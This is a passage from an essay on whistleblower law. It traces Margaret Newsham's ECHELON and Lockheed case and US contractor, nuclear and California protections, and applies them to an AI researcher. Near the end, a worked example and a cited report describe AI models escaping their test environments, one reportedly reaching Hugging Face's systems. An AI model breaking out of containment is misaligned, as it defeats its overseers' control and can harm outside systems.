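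More than one of these explanations could be true. An employer might dismiss an employee because she complained to her managers, refused an assignment and arrived late for work. But a whistleblower law would treat these reasons very differently. A worker who reports fraud has a better-recognized claim to protection than one who turns down a project, even for a good reason.

The order of events is also uncertain. *Ekstra Bladet* reported that she sued for wrongful dismissal and contacted the auditors immediately after losing her job. If so, any retaliation must have been for something earlier than her report to the auditors, such as a complaint inside the company, and a law that protected only reports to the government would not have helped her. Alternatively, she may have gone to the auditors while still at Lockheed and lost her job because of it. The Ninth Circuit placed the meeting in March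 1984 but gave only the year for her discharge. The appeal was about billing, so the judges did not need to settle which came first.

Newsham's account to *Ekstra Bladet* is the most specific about the sequence of events, and the court's statement that she contacted the auditors with an attorney supports it slightly. Someone who had just been fired would probably have an attorney, but a cautious employee who still had her job might have hired one too. Newsham was also speaking fifteen years later, and the newspaper got some of the surrounding facts wrong. For example, it described the audit agency as an "internal security commission" that had arranged her congressional hearings.

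Newsham told the Danish reporters that after her dismissal she had a seizure that left her temporarily paralyzed, then a cardiac arrest and cancer. Her husband was a head of security at Lockheed, and she said he had endured harassment because of her before he asked for a divorce. She kept a trained guard dog and had a loaded pistol under her mattress. She blamed her poor health on the pressure of the case, which is possible but impossible to check.

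Some of what she told the reporters is doubtful. She said that nearly half of her former colleagues on secret projects were dead or mortally ill, and that Lockheed's headquarters in Sunnyvale stood on a highly radioactive dump. Elkjaer and Seeberg did not confirm either claim. Her employment history is much better supported, because their newspaper had a copy of the Defense Department order that stationed her at Menwith Hill. She seems to be a good witness to the systems she managed and a less reliable one on matters outside her work.

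### Congress and the press in 1988

The House intelligence committee seemed interested at first. Its staff told reporters they were "digging into it" despite the extreme secrecy of the systems. According to Campbell's 1988 article, investigators subpoenaed other witnesses and asked for ECHELON's complete plans and manuals. He also reported that Newsham's evidence about overcharging had become part of a major congressional inquiry into defense contractors. Thurmond spoke to the NSA and then said he did not believe it had intercepted his call. Campbell suggested that Thurmond might not have wanted to cause trouble because he was such a loyal supporter of the Reagan administration.

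According to Campbell's later account, the call was never substantively investigated and the committee made no report to Congress. Because the committee worked in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff found an innocent explanation or gave up. Newsham could not tell either, and she told Campbell that investigators had talked about subpoenas and plans but that nothing had happened.

The press coverage began in two regional newspapers. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* broke the story of the Thurmond call in July 1988. The *Mercury News* put the surveillance allegation on its front page on July 2 and the billing suit there five days later. Campbell's article on ECHELON appeared in the British weekly *New Statesman* on August 12. The major national newspapers and television networks ignored it.

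Campbell hid how much Newsham had helped him. In his 1988 article, he named her as a witness to Congress but wrote that she "could not and would not" discuss classified information with journalists. That statement was presumably meant to protect her, since he also warned in the article that intelligence workers who spoke out faced jail. He attributed a list of Menwith Hill's projects to sources unconnected with her, and did not disclose until 2000 that she had been his main source.

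Newsham's anonymity was therefore only partial. Anyone could read that she had gone to Congress, which had a right to hear her, but her help to a journalist stayed secret for more than eleven years. This partial anonymity probably protected her better than Fellwock's pseudonym had protected him. But readers could not tell how much of the article rested on one person, and they could easily have taken it as independent support for what she had told Congress.

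Newsham gave the first insider account of ECHELON. ABC News interviewed her in 1992 but never broadcast the interview. Campbell thought that the full details of the system would probably never have received serious attention without Nicky Hager, a New Zealand writer who interviewed several members of that country's signals intelligence agency for his 1996 book *Secret Power*.

### The European inquiry

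European politicians became concerned about ECHELON in the late 1990s, partly because its targets included their own countries' communications. The European Parliament commissioned studies of it, including one by Campbell in 1999. Newsham gave her interviews to *Ekstra Bladet* that November. Campbell named her as his source, with her permission, on February 25, 2000, and she appeared on *60 Minutes* two days later.

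The *60 Minutes* report gave her a large audience, but it exaggerated what ECHELON could do. Its presenter said the system captured virtually every electronic conversation in the world. Mike Frost, a former Canadian signals intelligence officer, told him that a woman had ended up in a database of possible terrorists after saying on the phone that her son had "bombed" in a school play. The program offered no evidence for this beyond his word.

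Goss provided the most useful evidence about oversight. He told 60 Minutes that when he asked the NSA for correspondence about its safeguards for Americans, one of its lawyers replied that the agency did not need to share it with his committee. The NSA handed it over only after he threatened to cut its budget. Goss was fairly sure that the safeguards were working, but an employee who relied on the committee in those years was relying on people who sometimes had to pressure the agency for basic information.

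The program also repeated allegations from an earlier European Parliament report that the NSA had helped American companies win contracts. In one case, the aircraft maker Airbus had supposedly lost a $6 billion sale to Saudi Arabia because of intercepted faxes and calls. The State Department denied that such spying took place, according to CBS News' *Ex-Snoop Confirms Echelon Network*.

In July 2000 the European Parliament set up a temporary committee to establish whether ECHELON existed and what it was for. The committee could not compel the NSA to cooperate. When a European delegation came to Washington, the NSA and other agencies cancelled its appointments. An NSA newsletter from 2005 describes the affair with some satisfaction. The Intercept's *After 27 Years, Reporter Who Exposed ECHELON Finds Vindication in Snowden Archive* (2015) quotes the newsletter's advice never to wrestle in the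 mud with pigs, because "they like it, and you both get dirty."

The committee had to work instead from clues such as antenna size, declassified American documents and statements by former insiders. *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* (Schmid, 2001) listed Newsham among these insiders but repeated the common mistake of calling her a former NSA employee. The committee adopted the report by 27 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

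The European Parliament's *Echelon interception system* (2001) was more cautious than the headlines of the previous two years. The committee had no formal proof but considered the existence of a global interception system "no longer in doubt." It found that the system's purpose was to intercept private and commercial communications, not military ones. But it also concluded that the system's capabilities were not nearly as extensive as parts of the media had assumed, and it found no evidence that anyone had used the system to distort business competition. This last finding is not very reassuring, because the agencies that would have held such evidence had refused to talk.

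On September 5, 2001, the European Parliament adopted the resolution by 367 votes to 154, with 34 abstentions. The resolution called on member states to guarantee all European citizens the same privacy protection. In Campbell's view, the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington six days later ended any prospect of limiting mass surveillance.

### What official documents confirmed

Official confirmation began before Edward Snowden leaked the NSA's files in 2013. In 1998 and 1999, the intelligence specialist Jeffrey Richelson used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain Navy and Air Force documents about ECHELON. Telepolis quotes a 1991 document that gives the task of a station at Sugar Grove, West Virginia, as "to maintain and operate an ECHELON site."

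The same leaked NSA newsletter that mocked the European inquiry acknowledged that ECHELON existed and targeted communications satellites. Other leaked files described the Dictionaries, ECHELON's keyword computers, as engines for scanning text. The plans Newsham gave Campbell listed equipment for a secret project called CARBOY II, but she did not know where CARBOY was. The files identified it as a satellite interception operation at Bude, in southwest England, which is strong evidence that her plans were genuine.

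The documents gave less support to the more dramatic accounts of ECHELON. Early European reports had said it intercepted every email, telephone call and fax in Europe, a claim Campbell called erroneous in his *Telepolis* article. Computers could search written messages for keywords but could not do this effectively with speech. The Intercept found no evidence in Snowden's files that the NSA routinely scanned telephone calls for keywords in 1999, when protesters tried to overload the system by sending as many suspicious words as possible.

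Intercepting a message was also very different from reading it. In a 1992 speech, William Studeman, a former NSA director, described an unnamed intelligence system that took in a million items every half hour. Filters discarded all but 6,500, and 1,000 of these met the criteria for forwarding. Analysts normally selected ten and produced a single report from them. Newsham's worry was about who decided what the filters would keep, and it applied however much they discarded.

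Campbell's account of the leaked files does not mention the Thurmond call or any deliberate targeting of American politicians. But the United States was the largest owner and user of the Intelsat satellites that ECHELON intercepted, so the system would have picked up many Americans' communications, quite possibly including a senator's. The claim that someone at Menwith Hill chose to listen to Thurmond still rests on the word of Newsham and the colleague who handed her the headphones.

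## Protection tied to government jobs and contracts

When Lockheed dismissed Newsham in 1984, federal law gave her no way to challenge the dismissal as a reprisal for reporting fraud. Congress created two such remedies in October 1986 and has added others since. All of them depend on a link to the government, such as a job, a contract or a claim for public money. Newsham had that link because her complaints were about government contracts, but an AI researcher may have it only if her employer sells to a federal agency.

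### The 1978 law for civil servants

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the *Civil Service Reform Act of 1978*, which became law that October. The Act forbade federal managers to punish employees or job applicants for disclosing information they reasonably believed showed lawbreaking, mismanagement, serious waste, misuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees could therefore be protected even if they turned out to be wrong.

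The Act let employees report to anyone, even a newspaper, unless a law specifically prohibited the disclosure or an executive order required secrecy for reasons of defense or foreign affairs. They could still take secret information to an agency's inspector general or to the Special Counsel, an official who investigated reprisals. In many cases, employees who faced reprisals had to rely on the Special Counsel to act. Since 1989, they have been able to take their own cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes.

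The main exception was for intelligence agencies. Congress excluded the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA by name, and let the President exclude similar bodies. It separately protected FBI employees who reported to the Attorney General, so it evidently thought that a secretive agency could have a safe internal channel, but it gave NSA employees no comparable protection. The Act did not cover Newsham when she worked at Menwith Hill because a private company employed her, but it would not have covered an NSA civil servant there either.

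*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet the danger standard. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an employee should be able to describe the nature of the harm, how likely it is and when it might happen. The summary cites the case of Teresa Chambers, a U.S. Park Police chief who lost her job after telling a newspaper that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. The Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement in 2011. Her case fits the paper's view, because too few officers on patrol is a fairly ordinary danger.

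Sayidali and her co-authors also say that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which uses this standard, covers only government employees, and that protections for private workers generally cover only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. This is broadly right, but the laws for contractors' employees are an important exception.

### Two laws for contractors' employees

The law protecting defense contractors' employees dates from October 18, 1986, and is now section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Before 2008 it protected only reports of a "substantial violation of law" related to a contract, so it did not cover an engineer who reported that legal equipment was dangerous. In 2008 Congress extended it to reports of danger, gross mismanagement, and gross waste.

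A similarly narrow law, 41 USC 265, protected employees of other agencies' contractors who reported a substantial violation of law to a member of Congress or an authorized official. In January 2013 Congress enacted a much broader law, 41 USC 4712, which began that July as a four-year pilot program. Congress made it permanent in December 2016.

Section 4701 now covers contracts and grants from the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 covers those from the rest of the government. Both protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. They are broad enough that a recent appeal under section 4712, the Ninth Circuit's *Krzesni v. Wellpinit School District* (2026), concerned a former school district employee. The court ruled for the district.

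Both laws list who may receive a report: members of Congress, representatives of congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement and the courts. Since 2013 the list has also included anyone at the company whose job is to investigate or deal with misconduct. It does not include journalists, or a government laboratory that tests AI models unless the person at the laboratory who receives the report also oversees the company's contract.

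An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order the company to take the employee back and to pay damages, lost wages and legal costs. If the agency refuses, or has issued no order 210 days after the complaint, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. Employees cannot waive these rights in an employment contract.

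A company also cannot normally excuse a dismissal by saying that a government official asked for it. The exception is an order that the official had authority to give and the company had no choice but to follow. This rule would bear on the Danish newspaper's claim that the NSA made sure Lockheed fired Newsham. If an official had only pressured Lockheed, the company would still be responsible, but an order to remove her from a secret project might fall under the exception.

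These protections generally work only against the employee's own employer. In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC*, Barry Angeline had trained disaster agency staff in Puerto Rico while working for a firm two steps down a chain of subcontractors. He contacted congressional offices about mismanagement and reported a trainee who had asked for the exam answers. He then lost his place on the project and sued the lead contractor. A federal district court rejected his argument that he could sue any contractor. It held that section 4712 covers only actions by an employer against its employees or, at most, actions by another organization with similar authority. But it let his case continue because the lead contractor had not shown that it lacked such authority.

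This could easily matter at an AI company, where people from outside firms may help test models. If the company tells one of those firms to take a tester off the project, the tester's employer may have only followed a customer's instructions.

### The False Claims Act and Newsham's dismissal

Nine days after the defense contractor law, Congress amended the False Claims Act, under which Newsham sued Lockheed, to add a clause against retaliation. The clause, now in section 3730 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, protects employees, contractors and agents who take lawful steps to support a fraud suit or make "other efforts to stop" violations of the Act. It does not list approved recipients for reports. Employees can sue in federal court within three years without first complaining to an inspector general, and those who win get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs.

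The original clause was tied more closely to lawsuits. The American Hospital Association's marked-up copy of the 2009 changes shows that Congress struck language about an action "filed or to be filed" and added the words about other efforts. An employee who urges her manager to correct a false invoice, with no thought of suing, has a better claim under the newer wording.

Neither 1986 provision would have helped Newsham. The defense contractor law applied only to reprisals on or after October 18, 1986. Congress set no such date for the False Claims Act clause, so the courts had to decide whether it covered earlier dismissals.

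Michael Hyatt's case was very like Newsham's. Northrop, another defense company, dismissed him in May 1986, about five months before the clause became law, and he sued over fraud and over his dismissal. In *Hyatt v. Northrop Corporation* (1996), the Ninth Circuit held that he could not use the new clause because, even if Northrop had retaliated, its conduct was "technically 'innocent' in the eyes of the federal law" at the time. The Supreme Court later made the Ninth Circuit reconsider another part of the decision, but *Hyatt v. Northrop Corporation* (1998) left its ruling on the clause unchanged. Lockheed dismissed Newsham two years before Northrop dismissed Hyatt, and the same appeals court heard her case, so she would almost certainly have lost on this point too.

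Hyatt persuaded a jury that Northrop had wrongfully discharged him under state law. Other defense workers of that period might therefore have had a claim under state law too, although only federal law was written for people who reported fraud against the federal government.

If Lockheed dismissed her for the same report today, she would be in a much stronger position. The contractor laws protect reports of false billing, and the Pentagon's auditors would probably count as officials who oversee the contract. It would also matter less whether she lost her job before or after she met the auditors. An earlier complaint to the right person inside Lockheed could count as well.

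She would still face a serious obstacle, because the current contractor laws exclude much of the work done for intelligence agencies. Some of Lockheed's contracts were with those agencies, and the "icebox" workers in her complaint were waiting for access to secret projects. The False Claims Act clause has no intelligence exception, so it would probably be her best protection, even though Congress designed it for fraud suits rather than employment.

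### Intelligence contractors and Edward Snowden

Neither contractor law protects a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if the information relates to an intelligence agency's activities or the employee discovered it while working for such an agency. *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, a U.S. House of Representatives guide to both laws, explains that separate laws cover intelligence contracts. For several years, those laws gave contractors' employees very little protection.

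A 1998 law let intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but gave them no remedy if their employer punished them for doing so. In October 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which prohibited reprisals against intelligence employees who reported wrongdoing through approved channels. Its protection against dismissal covered the agencies' own employees but not people who worked for their contractors.

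Snowden was one of those people. In 2013 he worked on NSA systems in Hawaii for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and that June newspapers began to publish the documents he had taken. Two months later, Obama argued that Snowden had other ways to raise his concerns, and cited the directive. The argument was weak because the directive would not have stopped Booz Allen from firing Snowden.

On a plain reading, the earlier version of the defense contractor law still covered Booz Allen's employees while Snowden worked there, so the usual reply that he had no protection at all is a little too simple. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the U.S. Code's notes on section 4701 show that the law had no intelligence exception until Congress added one in 2013. The exception took effect on July 1, after the leak, and applied to contracts and task orders from that date, or to older contracts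 modified to include the new terms.

The protection would probably not have helped Snowden much. It covered reports to members of Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials about waste, mismanagement, danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to a Defense Department contract. The mass collection of telephone records does not fit easily into any of these categories, and the law did not cover reports to newspapers. But a colleague who told an inspector general that Booz Allen was overcharging the NSA would have had a reasonable claim to protection in June 2013 and might have had none under a new contract that July. Congress removed this protection in the same act that strengthened protections for most other contractors' employees.

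Congress later restored some of this protection. A 2014 statute wrote the directive's protections for agency employees into law, and a January 2018 statute extended them to contractors' employees. The 2018 law protects them from losing their jobs or security clearances for reporting a violation of federal law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger. They must report to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general or a member of a congressional intelligence committee. The law leaves enforcement to the President and provides no equivalent to the jury trial available under section 4712.

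Newsham's surveillance complaint would fit this law well, because she took it to the House intelligence committee and believed the eavesdropping was illegal. But she went to the committee only after losing her job. Snowden's disclosures to journalists would still be unprotected.

### Which AI companies hold federal contracts

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, arranged for those agencies to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for $1. The low price should not affect employees' protection, since section 4712 sets no minimum value for a contract.

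The contractor laws may not protect every employee of these companies, partly because of the type of agreement involved. The Defense Department used "other transaction" agreements for its awards to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are flexible arrangements for prototypes that fall outside the ordinary rules for government purchases. Section 4701 protects employees of a person "awarded a contract with an agency." An other transaction agreement is a contract in the everyday sense, but a company could argue that Congress meant only ordinary procurement contracts.

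The other difficulty is that the contractor may not be the researcher's employer. The Defense Department said OpenAI's part of the deal belonged to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A researcher paid by a different OpenAI company might have to show that her employer was also a contractor or subcontractor. This matters because the court in *Angeline* thought the law mainly concerned employers and their own employees.

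Agreements also end, so a 2025 award is poor evidence that a company is still a contractor. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of its models. An AI researcher could gain or lose legal protection because of negotiations she knew nothing about, even if the danger that worried her had not changed.

### Warnings that have nothing to do with the contract

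Most safety concerns at an AI company are likely to involve its commercial models, not its work for an agency. Whether section 4712 covers them depends on its wording. The section covers mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, abuses of authority and violations of law related to one, and waste of federal funds. It also covers dangers, without requiring a link to a federal contract, grant or funds.

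Read literally, the law would protect any federal contractor's employee who warned a listed recipient about a danger anywhere in the company's business. If a company had sold one chatbot to one agency, its researchers would be protected if they reported a danger from a separate model that no agency had ever used. Section 4701 supports this reading even more strongly, because it covers Defense Department contracts, NASA contracts and danger in three separate paragraphs. Courts generally assume that Congress acted on purpose when it included a condition in one place and omitted it nearby.

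The Small Business Administration (SBA) describes section 4712 more narrowly, as protecting disclosures "about a Federal grant or contract," although its own list of protected disclosures doesn't require a reported danger to involve a grant or contract. A judge is unlikely to follow a summary on an agency's website over the text of the statute.

I expect a company's lawyers would rely more on the complaint procedure. An employee must complain to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved." If the danger is unrelated to any agency's contract, it is hard to say which agency that is, or why its inspector general should spend six months on the case. Read literally, the law would also require a carmaker that sold a few vans to the Forest Service to give this protection to every worker who told a member of Congress about a dangerous family car. A judge might doubt that Congress meant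 to do this in a law about contracts, although many people would think that worker deserved protection.

Courts have enforced the contract requirement where it appears. In *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services, LLC* (2023), a drunken co-worker shoved Sana Kappouta at a bar in the U.S. Embassy compound in Baghdad. She was unhurt and reluctant to report it, but did so when the State Department and her employer asked her to. The employer then tried to transfer her, admitted that the report was the reason, and fired her after she at first refused to go. She lost her case because, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, it was doubtful that she could reasonably have believed the shove fell under any of the subjects the defense contractor law covers. The court focused on when a violation of law is "related to" a department contract. The danger item doesn't contain those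 words, so the decision does not settle how broadly it applies.

*Angeline* is similarly inconclusive. The court saw nothing obvious in the text of section 4712 that would limit claims to people working on the same contract. That might help an AI researcher, but the court mentioned it as a reason for caution, because without some limit people could sue contractors they had almost no connection to. A judge with the same worry might decide that the danger must relate to the contract.

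Neither court ruled on a danger outside the contract, and the question appears to be unsettled. The employee has the better argument from the wording, but the company could point to real practical problems.

Intelligence work complicates this further. Suppose an AI company has contracts with both the NSA and the Energy Department, and a researcher finds a danger in its commercial model. She can still try to use section 4712, because the danger does not relate to the NSA's activities and she did not discover it while working for the agency. If she found the same danger while adapting the model for the NSA, she would have to rely on the 2018 law. If the NSA were the company's only federal customer, she would have difficulty using the contractor laws even for a danger in the commercial model, because those laws do not apply to intelligence agencies and there would be no other agency to investigate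 her complaint.

### The researcher who told a congressional office

The researcher in the worked example learned that a model had repeatedly left its test environment. She told a congressional office and lost her job a month later. How far federal law protects her depends heavily on facts about her employer.

| Her employer's situation | Likely federal protection |
|---|---|
| It has no federal contracts or grants and has claimed no federal money | None of these laws |
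| It was testing the model for a civilian agency | Section 4712 |
| It was testing the model for the Defense Department | Section 4701, if the agreement counts as a contract |
| It has a federal contract, but the model was a separate commercial product | Section 4712 or 4701, but unsettled |
| She found the problem during work for an intelligence agency | The 2018 law, if she told an approved recipient |
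| It lied to an agency about the test environment in order to get paid | The False Claims Act clause, if she was trying to stop the fraud |

Even in the favorable cases, her protection depends on whom she told. The contractor laws cover disclosures to "a Member of Congress or a representative of a committee of Congress." A committee's investigator clearly qualifies. An aide in a member's personal office is not listed, although a court might well treat telling the aide as telling the member. Under the 2018 law, the member would have to sit on an intelligence committee.

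She would also need a more specific warning. The model has escaped several times, which is good evidence that it could escape again, but she has only a general worry about what it might do next. Sayidali and her co-authors mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who foresaw such an attack could at least name a method and a victim. She would still have to explain why a break-in at another company's computers endangered public health or safety, which would be much easier if the computers belonged to a hospital.

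## Protection for private employees under nuclear safety and California law

In July 1984, four months after Newsham met the Pentagon's auditors, General Electric dismissed Vera English, a laboratory technician at its nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. English had complained to her managers and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. Unlike Newsham, she could turn to a federal law against retaliation. The law covered private companies because their work was dangerous, whether or not they had government contracts.

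### The nuclear clause of 1978

In November 1978, Congress amended the Energy Reorganization Act to forbid companies with Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses, applicants for licenses, and their contractors from punishing employees for starting or assisting a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, or for taking part in any other action to carry out those laws' purposes. An employee had 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, which could order the company to reinstate her and pay lost wages and damages.

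A Labor Department judge found that General Electric had broken the law, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed English's complaint as late. The Secretary counted the 30-day filing period from May, when the company gave her its final decision, rather than from her last day at work. In 1990 the Supreme Court let her pursue a claim under state law instead.

The 1978 text did not mention employees who told only their managers. This was a serious gap for quality control inspectors, whose job was to report defects inside the company. In 1984 two appeals courts disagreed about whether the law protected them. The Ninth Circuit, in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems*, protected an inspector in Washington State, reasoning that inspectors help enforce the NRC's rules every day. The Fifth Circuit, in *Brown & Root v. Donovan*, refused to protect an inspector in Texas who had filed a report within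 the company, because he had not contacted a government body. On that reading, an employee who reported a problem to her employer first took a bigger risk than one who went straight to the NRC.

Congress settled the dispute in October 1992 by protecting employees who told their employer about an alleged violation, who refused to do something unlawful after explaining why, or who testified before Congress about the nuclear safety laws. It also extended the deadline to 180 days. Since 2005, employees have been able to take their case to federal court if the department has not decided it within a year.

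### The contributing-factor test

The 1992 amendments also changed what each side had to prove. Previously, a company with both a lawful and an unlawful reason for dismissing someone could win by showing that it would probably have dismissed her anyway. Now the employee must show that her report was a *contributing factor*, meaning it played some part in the decision. The company then loses unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. Congress had introduced this test for civil servants in 1989.

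The difference matters most when the employee has given her employer something to complain about. English had deliberately left a contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape to show her supervisor that nobody was dealing with them. Lockheed said Newsham was a poor timekeeper. Under the newer test, if Newsham had shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, Lockheed would have needed strong evidence that it dismissed similarly late employees who had reported nothing.

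Under another law that uses the same test, an employee doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to punish her. The Supreme Court decided this in 2024 in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a case about an employee who had reported pressure to skew his research for investors.

### Why nuclear power is a closer model than the NSA

In several ways, a frontier AI company is more like the owner of a nuclear plant than like the NSA. Both are usually private businesses, both could harm people far from their premises, and an employee who reports a danger is usually accusing the company. Fellwock's and Newsham's complaints about surveillance accused the government, and Newsham had to take hers to another part of the same government. A nuclear engineer who finds a cracked pipe can report it to the NRC, which is separate from the company and can check the pipe because it has its own inspectors stationed at operating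 reactors.

But the nuclear clause relies on a detailed safety code. Federal rules and license conditions cover how companies design, test and maintain a plant, so an employee who finds a real hazard can usually name a requirement the company has broken. The United States has no comparable code for how securely a developer must confine an AI model during testing, and no federal agency that licenses frontier models and can inspect the companies that build them. California's SB 53, a law written for AI developers, fills part of this gap.

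Regulators do not always act on problems they know about. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, objected that the plant was moving hot fuel into its storage pool in a way he believed its license did not allow. The NRC's staff had known about the practice for years. His complaint became a national scandal when *Time* put him on its cover in March 1996. An AI inspectorate could be just as slow, but it would at least give employees an obvious place to report concerns.

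### California's claim for wrongful dismissal

California's courts created a broader remedy that was not limited to one industry. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), Gordon Tameny alleged that the oil company had fired him after 15 years because he refused to help it fix gasoline prices. The company said he was incompetent. The California Supreme Court held that firing someone for refusing to commit a crime is a wrong separate from any breach of contract, so Tameny could seek punitive damages as well as lost pay.

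Later decisions extended the claim to other dismissals that violate public policy but also set limits. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), an employee had warned his company that his new supervisor was under investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The court rejected his public-policy claim because the warning served the company's private interests. In *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), the court required the policy to come from a constitution or statute, so that employers could know in advance which dismissals were unlawful and judges could not award damages based on their own views about good conduct.

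A safety code can therefore make a large difference to an employee's case, as *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) illustrates. An inspector at an aircraft parts manufacturer had complained to his managers that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The court let him rely on federal aviation safety regulations because they carried out a policy set by statute. He needed only a reasonable suspicion that the company had broken the rules, and he did not have to have reported it to the government. An AI researcher who complains that her company released a model after it failed a safety test has done much the same, but she may have no equivalent regulations to rely on.

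The *Tameny* claim was four years old when Lockheed dismissed Newsham in California. Her separate suit for wrongful dismissal may have relied on it, since billing the government for idle workers would plausibly have been illegal. The claim would have been harder to make if Lockheed dismissed her for refusing a project that she thought could harm the government, unless the project itself was illegal.

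### Labor Code section 1102.5

Newsham narrowly missed a second form of protection. California enacted section 1102.5 of its Labor Code in 1984, but Lockheed dismissed her before it took effect on January 1, 1985. The section barred employers from retaliating against employees who told a government or law enforcement agency about a suspected violation of a statute or regulation. Amendments that took effect in 2014 extended this protection to reports made to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

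The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation. She is still protected if she is reasonably mistaken about the law or the facts, but a correct warning about a lawful danger is not enough to qualify her.

California applies the contributing-factor test to these cases. Its Supreme Court confirmed this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the case of a paint company's sales representative who said his manager had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that the company would not have to buy it back from a store. The test makes it easier to prove why a company dismissed an employee, but it does not help if the employee's report falls outside the section.

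Suppose the researcher who told a congressional office about her company's AI model works in San Francisco. Her dismissal a month after the report would help show the company's motive, but both California claims would probably fail because she cannot name a law the company has broken. A court also might not consider a congressional office a "government or law enforcement agency" under Section 1102.5. The section does cover information given to a public body conducting an inquiry, which would help her if a committee were already investigating.

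Additional facts could give her legal protection. If the model had entered another company's computers, she might cite laws against computer intrusion, although these generally require that a person acted knowingly. If her employer had assured investors that the model was securely confined, she might reasonably suspect securities fraud. Her legal case would then be about a false statement to investors, even though she went to Congress because she was worried about the model.

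Her position would be worse in some other states. In Texas, for example, the nearest equivalent to a *Tameny* claim protects employees fired solely for refusing to commit a crime, and this researcher did not refuse to do anything.

### The rule from Newsham's appeal

An employer can also sue an employee for speaking. Lockheed filed counterclaims in Newsham's case, and the dispute over them led to the only part of the case that is legal precedent for AI employees in California whose reports don't involve government money.

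California's anti-SLAPP statute dates from January 1993. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation," is a weak suit meant to burden a critic with legal costs. Judge Bryan explained in Newsham's 1999 appeal that ordinary remedies for baseless litigation do little to discourage such suits because winning is not their main aim.

The statute lets the person being sued file a special motion to strike. She must first show that the claim arises from something she did to exercise her right of free speech or petition in connection with a public issue. The company must then show that it will probably win. If it cannot, the court strikes the claim and the company pays her legal fees.

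The trial judge had refused to apply the statute to Lockheed's counterclaims because he thought it conflicted with the federal rules on pleading, dismissal and judgment before trial. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that both could apply because someone who lost the special motion could still file the ordinary federal motions. The court also worried that, if the statute applied only in state courts, companies with meritless claims would have a strong incentive to sue in federal court.

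This was only a partial victory for Newsham and Bloem. The trial judge had never decided whether they met the statute's conditions, so the appeals court sent that question back to him, along with their request for fees.

### What *Gopher Media* changed

The rule from Newsham's appeal narrowly survived a challenge in October 2025 in *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (Murguia, Bennett and Bress, 2025). After a quarrel over parking outside a San Diego pizza shop, the shop alleged that a marketing company had paid its employees to post more than a hundred negative reviews. The company asked the trial judge to strike that claim. The judge refused, and the company appealed immediately, as Ninth Circuit precedent had allowed since 2003.

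An eleven-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously ended that right. Chief Judge Murguia reasoned that deciding whether a claim will probably succeed involves much the same facts and law as the case itself, so an appeals court might have to consider the same issues twice. She acknowledged that a defendant might now have to go through a whole trial on a meritless claim. But the defendant could appeal afterward, and the ruling did not change the right to recover fees.

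The majority expressly declined to reconsider Newsham's case and assumed that the statute still applied in federal court. Four of the eleven judges would have overruled her case, and Judge Bress wrote for them that the statute is a state procedure that should not apply in federal court.

Federal courts had already stopped applying other parts of the statute, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026). The protection now differs considerably between federal and state courts.

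| Protection | California state court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| Special motion to strike | Yes | Yes |
| Legal fees if the motion succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate appeal if the judge denies the motion | Yes | Not as of right, though the trial judge may certify a question for appeal |
| Automatic pause on gathering evidence | Yes | No, where it conflicts with federal rules |
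| Bar on rewriting the complaint to avoid the motion | Yes | No |

The loss of immediate appeal has an exception for patent cases. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the marketing company's lawyers, Cobern, Handal and Bogorad, pointed out that the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reached the opposite conclusion about the same California statute six days later. If an AI company added a patent claim to its suit against a former employee, she might therefore keep the immediate appeal that she would lose in the Ninth Circuit.

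The right to fees is still useful. In *Reintegrative Therapy Association, Inc. v. Kinitz* (2026), two researchers had published an article that listed "reintegrative therapy" as a possible synonym for conversion therapy. An organization that trains therapists in a treatment of that name sued them for defamation and then dropped the case. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the researchers were still entitled to a ruling on their motions to strike, which they needed to recover fees. A company that sued an AI researcher and then dropped the case could still face such a ruling, although the decision is unpublished and does not bind later panels.

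### The Supreme Court since *Gopher Media*

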